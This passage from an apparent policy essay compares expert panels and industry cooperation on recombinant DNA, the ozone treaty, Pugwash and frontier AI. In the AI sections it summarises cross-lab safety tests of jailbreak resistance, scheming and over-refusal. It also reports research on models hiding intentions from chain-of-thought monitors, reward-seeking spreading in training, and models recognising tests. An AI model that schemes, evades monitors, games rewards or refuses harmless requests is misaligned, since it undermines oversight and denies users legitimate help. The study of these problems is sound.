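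The studies Haas introduced compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't. Such comparisons help to separate the experts' influence from other causes. One of the studies, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters that weren't politically contested, and Haas accepted that the distribution of power still shapes how far governments follow advice. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that most research on the idea had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single case studies, which can't show what would have happened without the experts.

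The theory is also harder to apply to AI developers. A minister who asks for advice usually knows less about the problem than the experts do, but a frontier developer often knows more about its own models than any outside panel, so the panel can do less to reduce the developer's uncertainty.

*Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006) compared assessments of environmental problems and found that three qualities mattered for their influence. An assessment has salience if it answers a question that decision-makers face, credibility if its science convinces them, and legitimacy if they think the process treated everyone fairly. These qualities can conflict. Engineers from the affected companies know which questions matter and whether an answer is realistic, but their presence may make everyone else suspect that the process is rigged. *The Epistemic Authority of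 Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* (Haas, 2017) argues that assessments of solutions depend on legitimacy for their influence. A panel on remedies therefore needs both industry's knowledge and a way to stop industry from distorting the result.

### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist elsewhere, objected in 1971 that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), many early workers in the field had trained as biochemists and knew little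 about handling microbes. Microbiologists had to point out the hazard to them. Advice works most simply in cases like this, where experts from a neighbouring field correct a mistaken belief.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist. The second joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group disagreed about a third, much wider class, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, and asked only for caution. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done some of the most important work in the field, also signed.

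The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That is hard to verify now, but a scientist gains little from an experiment he can't publish, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to benefit. Britain's Medical Research Council also essentially banned the experiments named in the letter, and one company sold the necessary enzymes with a notice not to use them for such work.

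The conference to decide what came next took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, plus 16 journalists and four lawyers. Senior researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle attended because the organisers expected the greatest hazards to come from industrial production. The participants agreed that the hazards were real but argued fiercely about which experiments posed them. Some refused to call any experiment hazardous for fear that the pause would become permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research outright if scientists looked careless.

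Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by estimated risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, added the idea of breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Participants no longer had to choose between a total ban and no rules. The conference recommended four levels of containment, from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench up to airlocks, showers and filtered air. It also recommended deferring certain experiments. The participants agreed because they had found precautions that most of them could accept, although they had not settled how dangerous the work was.

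The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. Its committee's first draft was laxer than the conference's recommendations. Forty-eight biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December 1975. The guidelines came out in mid-1976, nearly two years after the letter, and the suspended experiments could then resume.

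NIH had no legal power to regulate. Its guidelines covered only its own staff and the people it funded, and it had too few staff to monitor even them. But it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money. The government later extended the guidelines to industry by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed them.

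Compliance became less reliable as the commercial stakes rose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application broke no rule, but it showed that some of those calling for caution might also have a great deal to gain. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 and kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, lawfully avoided the guidelines by building an artificial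 insulin gene, which they did not cover because they dealt with natural genes from animals and viruses. In this case the rules steered a company towards a method that was probably safer as well as faster.

The moratorium is good evidence that experts can persuade their own profession to pause valuable research for a while, but weaker evidence about rival companies. Most of those who paused were academics who depended on one funder, and they expected the pause to be short. Some of the leaders, including Berg, were already worried enough to stop without a letter. They had another motive too. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. Researchers also had little time to become tempted to cheat, because participants at workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and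 NIH relaxed the rules.

### The engineers behind the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, foams, solvents and aerosol sprays. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use by half and to have independent panels review the evidence. The technology panel had the most direct effect on companies.

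For ten years before the treaty, people disagreed about whether companies could do without CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002) describes two estimates from 1979. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Both estimates were far too low, but supporters of deeper cuts couldn't prove it because most people with the technical knowledge worked for the companies that would have to change.

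The technology panel, set up in late 1988, therefore recruited members from those companies. Most members came from companies that bought CFCs. The organisers excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. The panel assigned a group of specialists to each use of CFCs. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 1989) listed five detailed reports behind the panel's first summary, including ones on refrigeration, foams, solvents and aerosols.

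Members of a group could tell when a colleague was exaggerating, because they worked on the same technical problems. They also had reasons to object, since a company selling an alternative wanted everyone to switch quickly, while the companies that would have to pay for the switch wanted more time. A claim that both sides accepted was likely to be sound. According to Parson, the panel repeatedly found that cuts could go further and faster than people had thought, and its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Governments rarely disputed these judgements and often relied on them when tightening the treaty.

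The members also solved problems while assessing them. A group might find a way to replace a solvent that no single company had worked out, and its members would then persuade the rest of their industry to adopt it. By 2002, fifteen years after the treaty, the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%, and companies had consistently stayed ahead of what the law required.

Companies lent these groups their best engineers mainly because the treaty had already imposed a 50% cut and further cuts looked likely. They don't normally do this for a body that may help governments regulate them. The groups were protected from competition law and brought together more expertise on each use than even the largest company had. Members also learned where new markets were opening and enjoyed working with the best people in their field. Chemical makers shared the cost of toxicity tests on the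 substitutes.

The panel was only one of several causes of the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international rules because CFCs were becoming less profitable and a ban would open more profitable markets for alternatives. They also stress the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. DuPont's customers filled the panel's groups, and DuPont's profits gave them no reason to want a change. But if the main suppliers were going to stop making CFCs, the customers would have had to switch eventually, even without a panel. The customers also moved faster than the law required, but that doesn't prove the panel was responsible, since a company that expects stricter rules next year has good reason to prepare this year.

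Comparisons between chemicals and between groups are more informative, because the same treaty covered them all. Parson found that groups whose members thought they could block further controls attracted little serious effort and wrote weak reports. Members withheld information when they expected a judgement to bring large gains or losses to particular companies. The phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide the treaty also covers, ran late. *A Critical Review of the Successful CFC Phase-Out versus the Delayed Methyl Bromide Phase-Out* links the delay to a lack of economic incentive in the United States and observes that industry interests dominate when the science is uncertain. Expert assessment seems to have sped up a change that companies already had reasons to make, but there is much less evidence that it could create those reasons.

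Parson contrasts the ozone engineers with the group that assessed ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members came mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups. They wrote broad chapters, and governments negotiated the summaries line by line. In 2002 Parson judged that the results had neither guided policy nor reduced emissions, although he thought highly of the panel's work on climate science. The difference in membership can't be the whole explanation, because few countries put a price on emissions at the time, so companies had little reason to send anyone.

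### What the AI panels have done so far

Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The independent writers had full control of the text. Their mandate was to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

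Staff from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on the second edition as reviewers. The writers considered their comments but did not have to accept them, and commenting did not count as endorsing the result. None of the 18 companies is Chinese, although China nominated a member of the advisory panel and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

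Developers changed their conduct in the period the second edition covers. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues (2025), in an interim update in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that three leading developers had recently added safeguards. But the companies were responding to their own tests, and many had promised safety frameworks in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. Here the companies mostly influenced the panel, which recorded what they had done. There appears to be no study of whether the report has changed any developer's conduct.

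The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to all UN members. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its members come from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Developers as such have no seats. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety.

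The panel's two chairs described its report as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Delegates discussed the findings in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and the next report is due in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). No one has yet traced a change in a developer's conduct to the panel, and no study of its effect appears to exist, which is unsurprising after five months.

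The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a narrower purpose. It came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, where researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers met academics from China and the West. The participants sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. The consensus is not binding, and at most it could directly change what laboratories choose to study. Nobody seems to have checked whether any developer altered its research plans because of it.

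Chinese companies have meanwhile contributed to a separate assessment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The report's contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some people worked on both this report and the *International AI Safety Report*, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was an informal reviewer of the latter. But American and Chinese developers have so far lent their staff to different reports, and a report can reassure a company about its rivals only if the company believes that they take the same report seriously.

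### Does disagreement explain the difference?

AI experts disagree about more than the ozone engineers did. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They also report that systematic data are scarce for several kinds of harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rank criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks, and consider the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "insufficiently understood". If slowing down is worthwhile under some credible estimates of the risk but not others, a company can choose the estimate that suits its plans.

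Disagreement did not stop the earlier experts, though. Opinions on replacing CFCs diverged widely in 1979, and the biologists at Asilomar never settled how dangerous their work was. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, and credits them with a key role in spreading the idea internationally. In each case it was enough for the experts to agree on a narrower question than how great the danger was, such as which laboratory precautions suited which experiment.

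AI panels may therefore have had less influence because they offer fewer usable remedies. The ozone engineers could tell a company that a particular substitute would work in a particular product. Few AI safeguards allow such a definite answer, although the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has about 50 pages on managing risks, about as many as on the risks themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains of immature methods and "limited quantitative benchmarks". In the earlier example, a company can look up what a safeguard costs, but nobody can tell it the value of *q* with much confidence.

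Parson identified three conditions for the ozone panel's success, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is narrow, but too hard for one company | Replacing CFCs in one use at a time | True of some testing problems; the largest developers may prefer to work alone |
| Members can check each other's claims and want different things | Buyers of CFCs, sellers of alternatives, officials and academics | Rival developers qualify; outsiders often lack access to the models |
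| Members gain by taking part, but no company has too much riding on the result | Help in meeting legal cuts | Most rules are voluntary, and a poor verdict on a company's safeguards could cost it customers |

The last condition looks hardest to meet. Companies that bought CFCs joined because the law was about to cut off a product they depended on. Companies that buy AI services face no such deadline. AI developers are more like the CFC makers, because new limits would apply to the products they sell. Parson thought companies first came because of the treaty's legal limits. If he was right, a better report alone would not give AI panels the same influence.

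Nobody has measured whether AI panels have had a weaker effect, and the oldest has existed for only about three years. Two older cases are also too few to show how much of their success came from the remedies and how much from the money and law behind them. But disagreement about the danger seems the least convincing explanation for a weaker effect, and this affects what a new panel should try to do. A group of engineers from rival developers could, for example, assess only which safeguards stop a model from helping a novice to make a biological weapon, how often they fail and what they cost. Developers have already added such safeguards on their own, and few customers would leave over them, so the companies would have less reason to hide what they know than if the panel judged their models as a whole.

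## Repeated meetings, trust and joint research

A company that accepts an expert panel's view of the danger may still doubt that its rivals will be careful. Years of meetings could reduce that doubt, because people who keep dealing with each other find out who is competent and who keeps promises. They may also discover problems they would rather solve together. There is some evidence that this happened among mobile phone engineers and Cold War physicists. AI developers have done joint research too, but mostly through direct arrangements between companies or individual researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's clearest contribution has been a shared research fund.

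### How trust could grow

Suppose company A thinks there is a 40% chance that company B is reliable. Suppose also that reliable companies keep 95% of the small promises they make at meetings, such as sending test data by an agreed date, and unreliable ones keep 60%. Each promise that B keeps multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. A's estimate rises to 51% after one kept promise, 73% after three and 87% after five. A broken promise multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, so breaking one promise after keeping three would lower the estimate from 73% to 25%, below the initial 40%.

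The numbers are only an illustration. A's trust grows only because unreliable companies break small promises more often than reliable ones. If a promise is so easy to keep that every company keeps it, the multiplier is 1 and A learns nothing. Attending a workshop is close to that kind of promise. A joint project is a better test because it takes up the time of good staff and gives each side chances to let the other down.

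Even then, A learns only how B behaves when little is at stake. A company that has sent its test data on time for two years might still refuse to delay a product worth billions. Askell and colleagues' advice to open up in small steps partly addresses this, since each step can involve slightly higher stakes than the last, but someone has to keep raising them.

Contact can also be useful without increasing trust. An engineer may learn at a meeting that a competitor is stuck on the same problem, or has already solved it, and the two companies can then work together because doing so saves both money.

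### Engineers on the same committees

*From the Bottom Up?* (Rosenkopf, Metiu and George, 2001) tested whether such contact leads to cooperation. It studied fewer than a hundred mobile network operators and equipment makers whose engineers and middle managers sat on the technical committees that wrote standards for cellular networks. Companies that shared committees went on to form more alliances with each other, even after accounting for the alliances they already had. The effect was weaker for companies that began with more alliances, as one would expect if committees mainly help companies find partners they don't yet know.

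The committee work came before the alliances, so the result can't simply reflect allies choosing to sit together. But some of these partners would probably have found each other anyway. Two companies that both planned to enter a new market, for example, might have sent engineers to the same committees and formed an alliance later, even if the engineers had never spoken. Companies in this industry also choose their committees with some care. They are more likely to join work on a new technical feature when their own technology differs from that of the company that proposed it, and when they have few other ties to that company.

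Companies also go to meetings to compete. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) found that companies connected through outside industry groups had more influence over the official standards for mobile networks. Many members of a busy committee may therefore be trying to get their employer's technology adopted.

An alliance in the mobile industry usually benefits both sides, because operators need equipment and equipment makers need customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell much the same thing to the same people. Rosenkopf and colleagues also counted business deals, not occasions when a company gave something up. Their study is decent evidence that technical meetings can lead to joint work, but it has little bearing on whether companies will accept restraint that hurts their own business.

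The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the Frontier Model Forum's working group on biological risks. The Forum reports that company staff and outside specialists met bi-monthly to discuss threats, tests and safeguards, and that these meetings informed three of its briefs. Nobody seems to have checked whether the meetings also led to joint projects between members. The Forum has only six members, so a study like the one on mobile phones would have very few pairs of companies to compare.

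### Physicists across the Cold War divide

Researchers at competing American companies can get to know each other at conferences, over lunch or by changing employers. Scientists in rival countries have fewer such chances, so organised meetings could make more difference to them. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 people from ten countries, most of them scientists, met in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The participants, including Americans and Soviets, attended as individuals, although the Soviets needed their government's permission. Needing permission made the Soviets less independent, but it also made it more likely that Soviet leaders would hear what they had learned.

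At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic instruments, nicknamed black boxes, that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Both governments took the idea seriously. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. He believed American officials had signalled that this would be enough, but informal conversations seem to have given him a false impression. The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections, and later seven, and the two sides never agreed. The test ban treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

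Missile defence is a more disputed case. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet participants disagreed at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences to President Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited these defences.

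Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, credits scientists' contacts with part of this change. He traced how arguments made at meetings reached Soviet officials and compared what happened under different leaders. Outsiders had trouble getting ideas to the top of the centralised Soviet government, but a leader who liked an idea could act on it quickly. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in 1985, and in 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site. These unofficial contacts produced a working demonstration of monitoring while the two governments still disagreed about whether a test ban could be verified.

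*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) explains Soviet restraint in the 1980s mainly by economic decline, which made competition with the United States too expensive. There is a similar explanation for the missile defence treaty. The Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly and the Americans were about to build a better one, so Soviet leaders had good reason to accept limits even if no scientist had persuaded them.

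Both explanations can be partly right. Economic pressure can explain why a government wanted to stop competing, while scientists influenced which limits it proposed and how it thought others could check them. There is fairly strong evidence that Pugwash supplied ideas for verification, but much weaker evidence that the governments would have kept racing without the meetings.

### The Chinese and Western dialogues on AI

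The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI equivalent of Pugwash. Participants first met at Ditchley Park in 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Their statements became more specific over the course of these meetings.

In Beijing, participants proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, signed along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In the Venice statement, participants asked governments to agree on emergency plans and to make developers show that their most capable models were safe. In Shanghai, participants including Hinton and Yao called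 for red lines that countries could verify. By themselves, these are joint statements, the lowest level of cooperation, because people signed them as individuals and their signatures did not commit any company to a rule.

No developer appears to have changed its rules because of these statements. The timing also makes such an effect hard to detect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first safety frameworks, which covered weapons and autonomous behaviour, came out before the Beijing meeting, and the Seoul commitments came two months after it. The scientists may have made those commitments more likely, but governments requested the commitments, and developers already had frameworks they could copy.

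The dialogues could still matter later, as the black boxes might have if the American and Soviet governments had been closer to a deal. If the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, they will need people on both sides who understand each other's technical arguments. But the American and Soviet physicists had the advantage that their governments owned the weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a head of state could affect the whole programme. In AI, scientists who persuade a government still have to persuade the companies developing the technology.

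### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The clearest case of joint work between competing AI developers took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A parallel report by OpenAI (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

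All six models were already on sale, and the testers used the same interface as paying developers. The main technical favour the companies did each other was to relax some of the filters around their models that would have blocked part of the testing. The companies did not try to rank the models exactly, since each knew its own models far better and had built its tests around them.

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude without the usual refusals invented difficult situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging. The scores for help with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. But the situations came from 250 starting prompts that Bowman and colleagues called fairly arbitrary, so only clear differences between models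 are informative.

| What the companies tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most permissive; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Excessive agreement with the user | Anthropic | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Rare, but most common in o3, at about 4% of extreme test cases |
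| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | OpenAI | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Resisting tricks that get around safety training | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
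| Scheming against the people in charge | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

OpenAI and Anthropic published results that were unflattering to both companies. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o often gave detailed help to simulated users asking about bombs or attacks on sporting events, and that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. The companies had shared their findings with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and they released their reports on the same day, so neither had to face public scrutiny before the other.

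It is harder to show that the exercise made any model safer. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude and that testing OpenAI's models had improved their tools. OpenAI found that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified generally matched problems it was already working on. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, released in early August, but credited them largely to its own training methods. Neither company reported delaying or withdrawing a model because of the tests.

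The timing also limited how much the companies could learn about each other. GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests ended, but Anthropic's testers never had access to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a company gains by cheating when rivals cannot see what it is building. Testing models that are already on sale doesn't let rivals see that work any sooner.

The two companies dealt with each other directly. Both were founders of the Frontier Model Forum, so contact there may have made the exercise easier to arrange. But any trust between them may have come from earlier personal ties. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and many safety researchers at the two companies knew each other long before the Forum began.

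In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) expects this division of labour to continue. He thinks a body like the Forum can help with broad principles, joint policy messages and some exchange of information, while direct relationships suit binding commitments and hands-on technical work. He suggests that, besides testing each other's models, companies share computing power for safety research and build models together purely to study safety. A more demanding option he lists is an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. His main worry is that companies will avoid such projects for fear of competition law.

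Testing each other's models also didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from fighting over business. In early August 2025, after the tests but before the reports on them came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies apparently kept safety work separate from the commercial dispute, which is encouraging, but the dispute also shows how easily either could end the arrangement.

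### The second agreement that never arrived

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted AI laboratories to do more safety testing of each other's models. In an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025), he argued that collaboration between laboratories was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage.

A year later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (The Information, 2026) reported that the companies had come close to a further agreement. It would have been legally binding, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and unexpected behaviour, and neither would have kept data from the tests.

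Reports conflict on what happened next. On September 22, 2026, Rai, relying on The Information's reporting, described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The Information's word "neared" fits Ehsan's account better, but doesn't rule out another attempt. Neither company appears to have announced a finished agreement.

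If the deal did collapse, a successful pilot and another year of contact were not enough to produce a lasting arrangement. In the earlier example, each company had seen the other keep a modest promise. A binding contract is a bigger commitment, because it gives a rival rights it could enforce in court and must specify what happens to the data. A forum could help by drafting one standard contract for all its members, so that each pair of companies would not have to negotiate its own.

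Outside evaluators may also have made developers less interested in testing each other's models. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, 2026). Such evaluators could see far more than a rival testing models already on sale, and a company doesn't have to worry that they will use what they learn to build a competing product.

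According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing their planned standards body since July 2026, when Hassabis proposed one with federal oversight. Years of contact in the Frontier Model Forum may have made this easier, but the discussions began just after his public proposal and growing pressure over safety, so there is little reason to give the Forum the main credit.

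### Research papers with authors from rival companies

Individual researchers from different companies have also worked together. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and the paper argues that people or other programs can read these steps for signs of bad intentions. It also argues that new training methods could make the steps unreadable or misleading. It asks developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

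Following the last request could put a developer at a disadvantage, because a training method that makes reasoning harder to read may also make a model better or cheaper. If every developer kept its models' reasoning readable, none would fall behind the others by doing so. A joint paper can help because each company learns from it that influential researchers at its rivals also want readable reasoning, though not whether executives there agree.

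OpenAI published a set of tests for this kind of monitoring in December 2025, but its researchers had already published a study of the problem in March, four months before the joint paper. They found that punishing a model for expressing bad intentions could teach it to hide them. OpenAI would quite likely have continued this work without the joint paper. The paper's effect would be easier to see if a developer with no earlier interest in the problem started measuring how readable its models' reasoning was.

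A more technical collaboration followed on December 3, 2026. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The framework is meant to explain why some traits spread during this stage. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking the reward itself instead of doing what the user wants. The paper is too recent to have changed how any company trains its models.

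Outside research organisations had a prominent role in both papers, and neither paper appears to have come out of an industry body. When the first appeared, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Researchers at such organisations can work with several developers without competing against any of them. They may therefore do some of what a forum is supposed to do, and they can start with a few interested people, without approval from six companies.

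### Paying for research together

The Frontier Model Forum has clearly played a role in pooling money. Its four founding companies paid into the AI Safety Fund along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype. The Forum reports two rounds of grants from the $12 million fund. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000 each. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, or about $470,000 each. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over.

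The grants have produced tools that competitors can share. The virology test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, is available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Anthropic, for example, ran it on Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. Developers can use such tests without paying to create their own, and results from different companies become easier to compare.

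But $12 million is a small amount for these companies, and some of it came from donors. In December 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced their own $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI. One developer and one donor thus committed nearly as much as the whole joint fund. The Forum's founders might well have paid for similar research separately, in which case the Forum mainly improved coordination.

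The makers of CFCs went much further. Within months of the Montreal Protocol's signing in 1987, they set up the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing to find out whether possible substitutes were safe for people. AlliedSignal, Atochem, DuPont and ICI began the work and soon brought in the other large producers. Derelanko, a toxicologist at AlliedSignal, counted 15 member companies in *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives*. By the mid-1990s, all 17 of the world's major producers were sponsors, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety* (1996).

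Each substitute cost $3 million to $5 million to test, and the companies had committed about $25 million by the time Derelanko wrote. If all 15 companies had tested all five substitutes separately, they would have spent $225 million to $375 million. The real saving was smaller, since few companies would have wanted to sell every substitute, but it was still large. The companies also had trouble finding enough laboratories for long inhalation studies, and making enough of a new chemical for the tests sometimes cost more than the tests themselves.

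Companies still competed outside the joint tests. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* described eight producers that shared the tests on one substitute, HCFC-141b, while racing to develop the best way to manufacture it. They hoped that coordination would bring results in five years instead of six or seven.

The toxicologists needed to know which impurities each company's product might contain, but a list of impurities could reveal to rivals how the company made it. Each company therefore sent its list to an independent accounting firm, which combined the lists and gave the toxicologists the possible impurities and their highest levels without naming the companies. The toxicologists could then set limits that applied to every company. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to pool results from safety tests that might otherwise reveal how they train their models.

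The programme did what its members wanted. By the time of Derelanko's account, more than 100 tests had taken place in over 15 laboratories, and they had found nothing that ruled out the substitutes for their intended uses. One substitute, HCFC-123, did need a stricter limit on workers' exposure than the CFC it would replace. *Biological testing of new fluorinated refrigerants* (Duminil, 1997) reported that the tests took seven years and gave reassuring results. These sources are mostly the industry's own accounts or summaries of its work, but a British minister, Lord Trefgarne, told the UK Parliament in 1990 that both British CFC makers were playing a full part, "consistent with their commercial priorities".

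| | CFC producers' programme | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | 15 producers, later 17 | Four developers and four outside donors |
| Amount | About $25 million committed in the programme's early years | $12 million |
| Who planned the research | The companies' own toxicologists | Outside researchers who applied for grants |
| Why members needed the results | They could not sell a substitute without safety data | Useful for testing models, but no sale depended on a grant |

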